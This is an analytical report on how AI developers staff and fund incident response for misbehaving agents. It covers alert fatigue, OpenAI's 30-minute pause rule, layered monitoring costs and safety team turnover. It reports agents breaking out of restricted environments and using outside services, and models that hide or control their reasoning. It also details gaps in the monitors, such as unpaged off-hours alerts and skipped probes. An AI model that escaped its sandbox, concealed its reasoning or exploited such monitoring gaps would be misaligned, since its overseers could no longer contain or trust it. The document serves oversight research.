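Responders spend most of their time on harmless activity, even when the monitor is good. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a month, ten of which are harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless sessions. Responders then receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts are real. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 336 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for two people. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless sessions, there would still be 11 false alerts for every real one.

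When the base rate, the share of all activity that is harmful, is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising this base-rate problem for intrusion detection.

When OpenAI began monitoring its coding agents, human reviewers had a much lighter workload than in the invented example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in five months up to March 2026, the system examined tens of millions of agent sessions and sent about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for human review. Many came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. Because software had sorted the sessions first, people had only six or seven alerts a day to review, few enough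 for a small team. It is harder to know how many harmful sessions the system missed. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to research workloads, where agents in hacking tests often do things that look alarming.

Analysts in security operations centres review alerts all day to defend companies' ordinary networks. When too many alerts are false, analysts begin to miss real attacks, a problem known as alert fatigue. The survey defines it by measurable results, including the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision and the share of harmless activity that analysts judge malicious. An AI developer could track both without asking staff to report their own fatigue.

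Security tools can produce too many alerts for people to review by hand. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) includes data from a real company where six detection rules in a single security tool produced 15,060 alerts in one week, or about 90 an hour. Someone also ran a simulated attack during that week. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, the company would need at least 30 analysts on duty at all times, which would require roughly 150 employees.

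Uetz and colleagues tested whether simple rules could rank real alerts above false ones, using eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test networks. They scored each alert on five features: its severity label, how many other alerts came from the same machine or user, how varied those were, how rare its type was, and whether it came at irregular times. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 0.5. Severity labels alone averaged 0.72, and the results differed widely between datasets. The best single feature averaged 0.87 and a weighted combination 0.92.

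This is good evidence that a small team can find more real attacks by reading alerts in a better order. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because the study measured the ranking of alerts, not analysts' behaviour, and assumed that every alert takes the same time to assess. Uetz and colleagues also mention companies that reported large gains from similar methods, including one whose false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%, but they call this evidence anecdotal. The method may work less well on AI agents, because alerts about a forbidden trick stop being rare when hundreds of agents copy it, and one of the five features would then make the trick look safer as it spread.

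A team that can't read all its alerts can also silence some of them, by raising the monitor's threshold or setting it to ignore a certain program or user. Each exclusion may be reasonable when an analyst adds it, but someone has to remove it when conditions change. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, concludes that such exclusions accumulate and persist. A developer that silences alerts during a busy month may therefore still miss such alerts after hiring more responders.

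### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to change what happens when responders run out of time. OpenAI's monitors raise their most serious alerts when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system then pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, its on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue.

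The rule's wording leaves responders some discretion. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI's own word is "expected". OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so an agent could keep going for an hour after the first sign without anyone missing a target.

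The queue model shows how a smaller team would lead to more pauses under the rule. Suppose the rule applied to every alert in the invented example, with the half hour counted from the alert's arrival. Even with unlimited staff, 22% of alerts would be unresolved after half an hour, because some assessments take much longer than the average of 20 minutes. The figure would be 25% with four responders and 37% with three. With three responders and eight alerts an hour, it would be 68%. Nearly all of those alerts would be false, so most of the pauses would stop harmless work.

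Without the rule, a harmful agent keeps running while its alert sits in the queue. An overworked responder can follow the rule by pausing every run she has no time to assess, so a staff shortage mainly results in halted work, provided someone answers the page and is willing to pause. Research managers therefore have a selfish reason to want enough responders, because their own experiments stop when there are too few.

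The September escape suggests that an incident can continue long after someone responds to the alert. Mediafax reports that a person began reviewing the alert about 18 minutes after the agent reached the outside chatbot, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Whether measured from the escape or the review, that far exceeds the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The monitor may have given the alert too low a severity for the limit to apply, or the responder may have lacked the confidence or the means to stop a large training run. More people on call would probably have made little difference. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

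Pauses also become harder to accept as they halt more work. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in response to the September escape, resuming on 1 October. A pause over one false alert should be far shorter, but a responder who knows how disruptive a halt can be may be tempted to declare an alert false on thin evidence. Managers can also avoid pauses by narrowing the definition of a critical boundary or raising the threshold for the most serious alerts. All of these weaken the rule while leaving it in place on paper, and they cost less than new staff.

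### When nobody answers

In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to page a responder at any hour for the most severe alerts. On 29 October, it acknowledged in a post that false alarms prevent it from paging responders around the clock for every workload. It does so only for alerts about frontier training. For other activity, it pages responders only during office hours, and it has turned paging off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

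This is a sensible way to protect responders from exhaustion, but office hours cover only about a quarter of the week. If an evaluation triggers an alert at six on a Friday evening, no one may see it until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The July break-in came from an evaluation and lasted about 58 hours over a weekend. OpenAI's current monitors might detect a similar attack within half an hour, but under these paging rules the alert could come when no one is at work to see it.

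An automatic stop could halt activity without waiting for a responder to wake up. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations if the people it paged did not respond quickly. In late October, it was still developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Some critical alerts could already pause a workload automatically, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

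OpenAI's stopping tool, Control Room, arrived in November. It gives every research job an identity number and checks that number each time the job requests output from a model. If Control Room fails, it blocks all such jobs. When a monitor asks it to end a job, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). An agent that acts every five seconds would take about seven more actions in that time. Programs it had already started on other computers might keep running, and in July the agents used an outside cloud service as a base.

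A developer with an automatic stop can decide how many night staff it needs by comparing their wages with the cost of idle chips. Suppose it gets 20 critical alerts a month, spread evenly over the week, and 19 are false. If nobody works outside office hours, the stop will halt 14 or 15 harmless jobs a month, and some will stand idle for a whole weekend. A developer might accept that for small experiments and pay for an on-call rota to protect its largest runs. Exempting those runs from the automatic stop could also save money, but they involve its most capable models, which it most needs to be able to stop.

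Somebody must also decide when a halted job can start again. That decision requires the investigation the responders had no time for during the night, and by Monday morning several research teams may be waiting for an answer. OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests in July shows the risk of deciding too soon.

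## What does compute buy, and can it replace responders?

A developer has to find out what a halted job did before deciding whether to let it restart. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so language models do much of this review, and the developer's compute budget limits how thorough it can be.

A developer needs some compute all the time to monitor its agents, and it needs more after an alert, when models read through the transcripts. Investigators then replay the event by running a saved version of the model in a copy of the environment. Once the training staff have a fix, they run the replay again to check that the fix worked.

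Replays take a lot of compute because a model may repeat the behaviour only occasionally. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100, investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After the repair, they would need another 300 runs without a repeat to be similarly confident that the rate had fallen below one in 100. If each run keeps one chip busy for ten hours, each set of 300 takes 3,000 chip-hours, or 125 chips for a day. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs would take ten times as much. A team with enough compute for only 20 replays would probably see nothing, and might conclude that an ineffective repair had worked.

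OpenAI has run tests of this general kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then used those failures to write new tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its new safeguards. It also invested in automation that uses its own models to simulate attacks on its research environment. But many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, and more chips would probably not have restarted them sooner.

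### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Checking everything an agent writes takes a lot of compute if the checker is a language model strong enough to judge the agent's work. OpenAI therefore checks most activity with little compute and uses more only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the 29 October post that also set out the company's paging rules, lists four automated layers followed by a human response.

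The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

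In the second layer, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). If something looks wrong, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was supposed to test, and run code in a closed environment to examine the evidence. In the invented weekend incident, the responder had to phone a researcher in the middle of the night to learn what the run was for. An investigating agent with good records could save her that call. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for cases that need someone to step in, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

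For sensitive work, including evaluations, training runs and internal coding, a fourth layer compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and information from earlier incidents. If an agent mistakenly believes its connection failed, the transcript will say that it failed, and only the network log can show that it didn't. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit reports that where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes.

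Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex do not pass through all four layers, but skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing this activity at least every 30 minutes. That would limit how long a bad action could go unread, but OpenAI would also have to pay for a language model to read all the harmless activity around it.

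Other developers use similar systems against misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind both screen first with probes that take little compute and then with a language model. Anthropic's version screens for misuse involving chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's for misuse involving hacking. Neither was designed to catch agents that misbehave on their own. A developer could therefore monitor its customers well but monitor very little of its own research.

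### What the 20% covers

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though it said the overhead varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to get output, rather than training it. At that rate, a job that uses 1,000 chips for inference would need about 200 more for monitoring. As Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out, this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

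The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that share, outsiders cannot work out the total cost or judge how much protection the monitoring provides. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, a company that monitored 30% of its inference would add only 6% to its total inference compute and leave the other 70% unmonitored. The company could then halve its monitoring costs by monitoring half as much, without changing the published 20% figure.

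The August estimate applied to a new, broader monitoring system. OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). After finding on 7 August that the newer Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI extended monitoring to all other inference in which Astra could use tools. By late October, the system also covered all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

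Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the other training and inference in which models could use tools. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on the ExploitGym evaluations, which were part of this other work. The only alerts came from ordinary security tools.

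METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI intended to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A developer can pay for full coverage without getting it, and may need people from outside the monitoring team to notice the gap.

### An invented budget

A simple example shows where the compute goes. All the figures are invented, and they are not an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's costs.

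A developer's detectors use 1% as much compute as the activity they monitor, and they flag 2% of that activity. A model reviews the flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest, which together make up 6.9% of all activity. Reviewing a piece of activity takes as much compute as producing it, so review adds 6.9%. The developer then investigates a tenth of the reviewed cases. Each investigation takes ten times as much compute as the original activity, which adds another 6.9%. In total, detection, review and investigation use 14.8% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

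| Cost, as a share of monitored compute | With a 5% sample | With a 1% sample | With no sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Review of flagged activity | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Review of the random sample | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Investigations | 6.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Total | 14.8% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the sample includes at least one of 20 missed incidents | 64% | 18% | 0% |

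The random sample accounts for two thirds of the bill and nearly everything in it is harmless, so it is the obvious place to look for savings. Dropping it cuts the total to 5%, but the monitoring may then seem to be working better because fewer cases reach the responders.

But the sample is the developer's only routine way of finding out what its detectors miss. Without it, investigators would have to wait for a victim to complain. If the detectors miss 20 incidents in a year, a 5% sample will on average include one of them. The sample will probably miss any particular incident, but it is a good way to discover a type of incident that the detectors miss. Investigators can then search old transcripts for the same behaviour and train the detectors to recognise it.

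Sheahan (2026) gives a reason to expect such misses. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, she argues that some failures appear only once people use a model for the full range of real tasks, however carefully its developer tested it. Detectors can miss these failures too, because developers build them from failures they have already seen or imagined.

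The example probably overstates how much compute the sample needs. Most sampled activity is harmless, so the reviewing model should send far less than a tenth of it for investigation. If it sent one case in 100, the total would fall to just over 10%, and the sample would take about 5%.

In the example, reviewing work takes as much compute as doing it. If the developer skipped the detectors and reviewed everything, as OpenAI does for Codex and its most advanced training runs, review alone would add 100% to its compute use. Real reviews can take much less, because a model can read a page faster than it can write one. A developer can also use a model that needs less compute, but the choice of model affects what the reviewer catches. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI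 gave no detection rates, and part of the difference arose because it had written the monitoring instructions to suit Sol.

Compute needs also rise during an incident. If hundreds of agents start misbehaving and the detectors flag 10% of activity instead of 2%, the total in the example doubles to 30%. A developer that had set aside only 15% would build up a queue of unread cases, as an understaffed team would. It could borrow chips from training, if somebody on duty had the authority to do so. It could also pause the flagged agents, which would free chips and slow the arrival of new cases.

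Moving money from compute to staff may be of little use. Suppose the monitored work uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $175 million a year. Dropping the random sample would save about $17 million, enough to employ more than 40 responders at $400,000 each. They could answer every alert quickly, but the alerts would cover only the kinds of behaviour that the detectors already recognised.

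### What an investigation costs

METR's investigation of the July break-in used $400,000 worth of model access, or about $300 per transcript. Its three investigators spent six days on site. At $2,000 a day each, a figure chosen only for comparison, their time would have cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the compute. An outside investigator without free access would have to pay for it or read much less.

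Hugging Face's problem was access, because the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse its log. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines solved this and avoided sending the passwords in the log to another company. Most of the work for such an arrangement comes before an incident, when staff have to choose and test a model and make sure there are enough chips to run it. For a company that does not build models itself, a subscription to a commercial model may be a poor substitute, even if it looks cheaper, because the supplier's filters can block the company's requests.

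AI developers are less likely to have this problem because they can usually run their own models without these filters, but they may still struggle to check the results. METR's three investigators could verify only a fraction of what their often unreliable AI agents reported. Extra compute would have produced more findings without giving the investigators more time to check them.

### What automation can take over

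Automation is clearly better than people at reading in bulk and reacting quickly. No affordable team could read the 50 million words that 1,000 agents might leave behind. An agent that acts every five seconds will take 180 more actions if an alert takes 15 minutes to reach a person, while an automatic pause could stop it after a handful. OpenAI uses automatic pauses for some critical alerts and plans to extend them. It also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

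Specialists are scarce as well as expensive. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that around 100 researchers were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and that the number had grown sixfold by 2025. Putting eight of them on a single on-call rota, as Google's staffing pattern would require, would use more than 1% of them. The article also reports that AI companies expect to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself, because they fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust", as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, puts it. That argument is about the speed of research, but incident response also has to keep up with the agents.

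OpenAI has gone furthest toward monitoring outside customers without using its own responders. For some uses of its strongest models, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its human reviewers. This saves OpenAI staff time, but someone at the customer has to assess the alert instead. A bank probably has a security team that can do this, but a small firm may have nobody. Asking the user to review the problem also will not help if that user caused it deliberately.

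How much work automation saves inside a company depends on which cases it leaves for people. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of false positives received about 1,009 alerts a month, nine of them real, and needed 336 hours to review them. Suppose it adds an investigating agent that correctly dismisses 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. People then receive about 109 alerts, which would take 36 hours at the old pace of 20 minutes each. But the agent has removed the easy cases, and if the remaining ones take an hour each, the work takes 109 hours. That saves two thirds of the original review time, a large gain but less than the 90% that someone planning a budget might expect. The agent also wrongly dismisses a real incident about once every two months.

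The on-call rota would shrink much less. A rota on Google's pattern needs eight people to cover the nights and weekends in a year, even if they are called only once a month. Automation can replace people who read alerts all day, but it does little to reduce the number needed to ensure that someone with authority and knowledge of the systems will answer at any hour.

### What automation leaves to people

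A model that reviews another model may make the same mistakes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July incident was mainly the work of an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports its best monitoring results with Sol itself. If two models learned from similar data and similar rewards, the reviewer might accept the agent's reasons for crossing a boundary. This is plausible, but OpenAI's accounts do not show that it has happened. *SecRespond* offers some indirect evidence, since the models it tested tended not to look beyond the problem an alert had pointed to. Five such models investigating together might agree and all miss the same thing.

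Comparing transcripts with network logs helps, because the logs do not depend on any model's judgement. A developer could also use another company's reviewer, if it could do so without sending its research to a competitor. People are a further safeguard, though not an especially reliable one, since human responders let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June.

OpenAI's monitors also depend heavily on reading an agent's reasoning, which may become harder. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI's own research found that punishing a model for bad thoughts in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. To avoid this, the company leaves a training run's rewards unchanged when a monitor raises an alert. It also runs the monitoring separately so that training does not have to wait, which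 saves time and expensive chips. But the monitor may then report an action only after it has happened, so the developer still needs a person or an automatic control to deal with the consequences.

OpenAI says that its newer models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company admitting it is unsure whether its research can preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve. The essay argues that this is too optimistic and that people should already have lost much of that confidence. How far confidence should fall is hard to judge without published detection rates, but the effect on staffing is easier to predict. If the reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will have to reconstruct what an agent was doing from its actions and network records. That takes longer and requires people who know the systems,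 so a developer that had cut its staff because monitoring worked well could have too few of them.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator also gets less practice for taking over when something goes unusually wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

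Her argument applies well to AI developers. In the first five months of OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, no alert reached the highest severity, so a responder hired for such alerts could have practised only on deliberate tests. New responders also learn what normal activity looks like by clearing easy alerts, and an investigating agent takes over those alerts. AI developers do have an advantage over the plants Bainbridge wrote about, because they keep transcripts. A responder who takes over can read what happened, or ask a model to summarise it, as long as the summary is right.

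A developer can make up for some of the lost practice by having people review a random sample of the alerts that its investigating agent has dismissed. In the invented example, the agent dismisses about 900 alerts a month. Reviewing 5% of them would take the team a total of 15 hours a month and would occasionally turn up a real incident that the agent had missed.

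## How much staff and compute do AI developers commit to safety and response?

The large AI developers publish very little about the staff and computing power they set aside for incident response. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered at least part of the institute's survey, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which may influence its choice of questions. But it also prints the companies' own answers, which are better evidence about incident response than the grades.

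### What the companies disclose

One of the index's indicators is whether a company has committed to tell governments, other developers or the public about serious incidents. In the late 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute researchers found no reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has since introduced one. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, dated February 2026, describes how staff decide whether an event is serious, notify an incident commander, assemble a team of specialists and report to the authorities.

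OpenAI said it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body when tests show that a model exceeds the risk level the company considers unacceptable. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments in a similar case, which leaves the decision to the company.

The survey also asked each company which parts of an emergency response capability it had. Z.ai ticked every item, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. OpenAI described formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas in several departments, but did not give their size. Anthropic referred the institute to its published frameworks. The index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

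These answers are weak evidence of readiness. OpenAI had already described its escalation thresholds and on-call rotas in the 2025 survey. Yet in May 2026 a team saw the agents' message board and news of it never reached the leaders responsible for response, and in June the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. OpenAI also told the institute that it can quickly return to an earlier version of a model, citing a GPT-4o update from spring 2025 that flattered users. That was a product failure, and withdrawing a chatbot update is quite different from finding and stopping hundreds of agents inside a research network.

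Z.ai makes more specific claims, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. It reports that its safety team has ten or more technical staff, who work mainly on product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Ten people are enough to staff one rota on Google's pattern, but Z.ai would need people from elsewhere to run separate rotas for security, alignment and training.

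The table covers each company that answered the survey, plus xAI. "Unknown" means that the answer is not in the sources named in this section.

| Company | Response plan | On-call cover | Safety staff | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework with an incident commander (February 2026) | Unknown | Names its teams but gives no number | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Formal plans with escalation thresholds (2025 and 2026 surveys) | Rotas in several departments, size unknown | About 200 (2026 testimony) | Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers (August 2026) |
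| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Names two teams but gives no number | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Plan with a named commander (2025 and 2026 surveys) | Day and night | "10+" technical staff | Unknown |

A company with a blank answer may still have responders. Google runs some of the largest on-call operations in the world, and its AI developers may well benefit from them. But outsiders cannot tell whether its on-call engineers would know how to handle a misbehaving AI agent.

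The institute's experts also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. They criticised the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.

### Counting safety staff

OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of its board and testified in the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He described teams for guardrails, catastrophic risks, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to an organisation chart by The Information, so about 4% of its staff worked on safety.

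It is hard to tell from this how many people could respond to an incident. Someone who writes rules for a model's behaviour may do valuable safety work without knowing how to shut down an agent. Kolter's list also may not include the security staff who dealt with the alerts in June and July. Three rotas of eight people would need only 24, so 200 could be more than enough, but it could also be far too few if hardly any of them are on call.

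In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the big AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which she called a rough estimate. By Kolter's count, OpenAI's safety staff alone would fill most of the seats on many such flights, so she and Kolter were probably counting different kinds of work.

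Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees. Forty study alignment or test models for dangerous abilities, 50 moderate customers' use of its products, and 30 protect its computers from intruders. Eight of these people share an on-call rota for incidents involving agents, with two on call at a time.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing | 40 | 2% |
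| The same, plus product moderation | 90 | 4.5% |
| The same, plus security | 120 | 6% |
| People on the rota for agent incidents | 8 | 0.4% |
| People on call on a Saturday night | 2 | 0.1% |

The company can triple its reported safety staff from 40 to 120 without hiring anyone, by also counting moderators and security staff. It has a reasonable case for including them, since moderators handle misuse and security staff trace intrusions. But if it then moved four of the eight people on its on-call rota for agents to product moderation, the total would still be 120, even though on-call cover for agents had halved.

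The share of employees can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the company hired 2,000 salespeople, the share would fall from 6% to 3%, even though no responder had left. If the same employees ran ten times as many agents, the share would stay at 6%, but each responder would face far more alerts. It would be more useful for incident response to know how many people are on call for each type of incident, how many alerts they get, and which systems they may stop.

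### OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was for research, so even if OpenAI had kept it in full, it would not have guaranteed any compute for monitoring or investigating incidents.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended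 the company's record and said it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Leike was in a good position to know what his team received, and Altman's reply did not contradict him. But his complaint does not show how much of the promised compute OpenAI delivered, and the wording of the pledge makes this difficult to judge. Transformer describes it as 20% of OpenAI's total compute, which would have grown with the company, while OpenAI's wording referred only to compute it had already secured.

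If a developer had secured 50,000 chips when it promised 20% of them to its safety team, it would owe the team 10,000. If it had 500,000 chips three years later, those 10,000 would be only 2% of its compute. A promise spread over four years also lets the company deliver most of the chips near the end, so the team might wait a long time without being able to prove that the company had broken the promise.

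OpenAI's 2026 estimate of monitoring overhead is also 20%, but it is unrelated to the pledge. In an August newsletter, OpenAI said it was investing the engineering work, time and computing resources needed for stronger safeguards, but it gave no amounts.

Safety funding may also have little to do with incident response. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had committed an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of it within 12 months of March 2026. That could pay for useful outside research and testing, but it would not add on-call staff at OpenAI.

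### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's preparedness team, set up in 2023, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

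The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. Constantin argues that no single team now looks at all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, though a manager with several teams may not have time to connect small signals from each.

It is also unclear how much changed in July. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that a spokesperson had already said in April 2025 that OpenAI's preparedness work was spread across several teams. Warnings were failing to reach the right people well before the reported breakup, so the reorganisation may have made the problem worse but cannot have been its original cause.

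OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. It disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026 and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's stated mission, so its closure probably had little effect on incident response. A change in safety leadership the same year could matter more. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

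When OpenAI closed its superalignment team in 2024, Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their organisations. The companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere, while critics said a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Both arguments apply to incident response. A responder benefits from knowing the researchers who designed a training run, but she may face more pressure to let the run continue if her manager is also responsible for finishing it.

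Frequent changes in leadership can also weaken a company's capacity to respond, even when it fills each post, because a new leader needs time to learn which warnings are outstanding and whom to call. Gizmodo lists several departures among OpenAI's safety leaders since Leike's, including those of Miles Brundage in October 2024 and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, a year later. None of these reports shows that a leader's departure delayed the response to a particular incident.

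### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denies punishing them for raising safety concerns but does not say exactly what they did. It also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

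The researchers believe that OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation, writes in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

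Outsiders cannot settle this, because a company may have legal reasons not to explain a dismissal and employees know only what their managers tell them. Thezvi, a blogger who criticizes OpenAI and sympathizes with the researchers, accepts that the company might have good reasons it cannot share. But OpenAI's vague explanation has made it harder for the remaining staff to know what they may tell outside investigators.

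That uncertainty could affect incident response. METR's investigators needed employees who could explain OpenAI's systems and find the right records. Korbak's replacement will need time to learn this work, and colleagues who fear for their jobs may share less or wait for a lawyer's approval. Outside investigators, who provide surge capacity, would then take longer to become useful. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. They also urged the company to keep its promise to bring in third-party evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Writing clear rules would cost much less than hiring more investigators.

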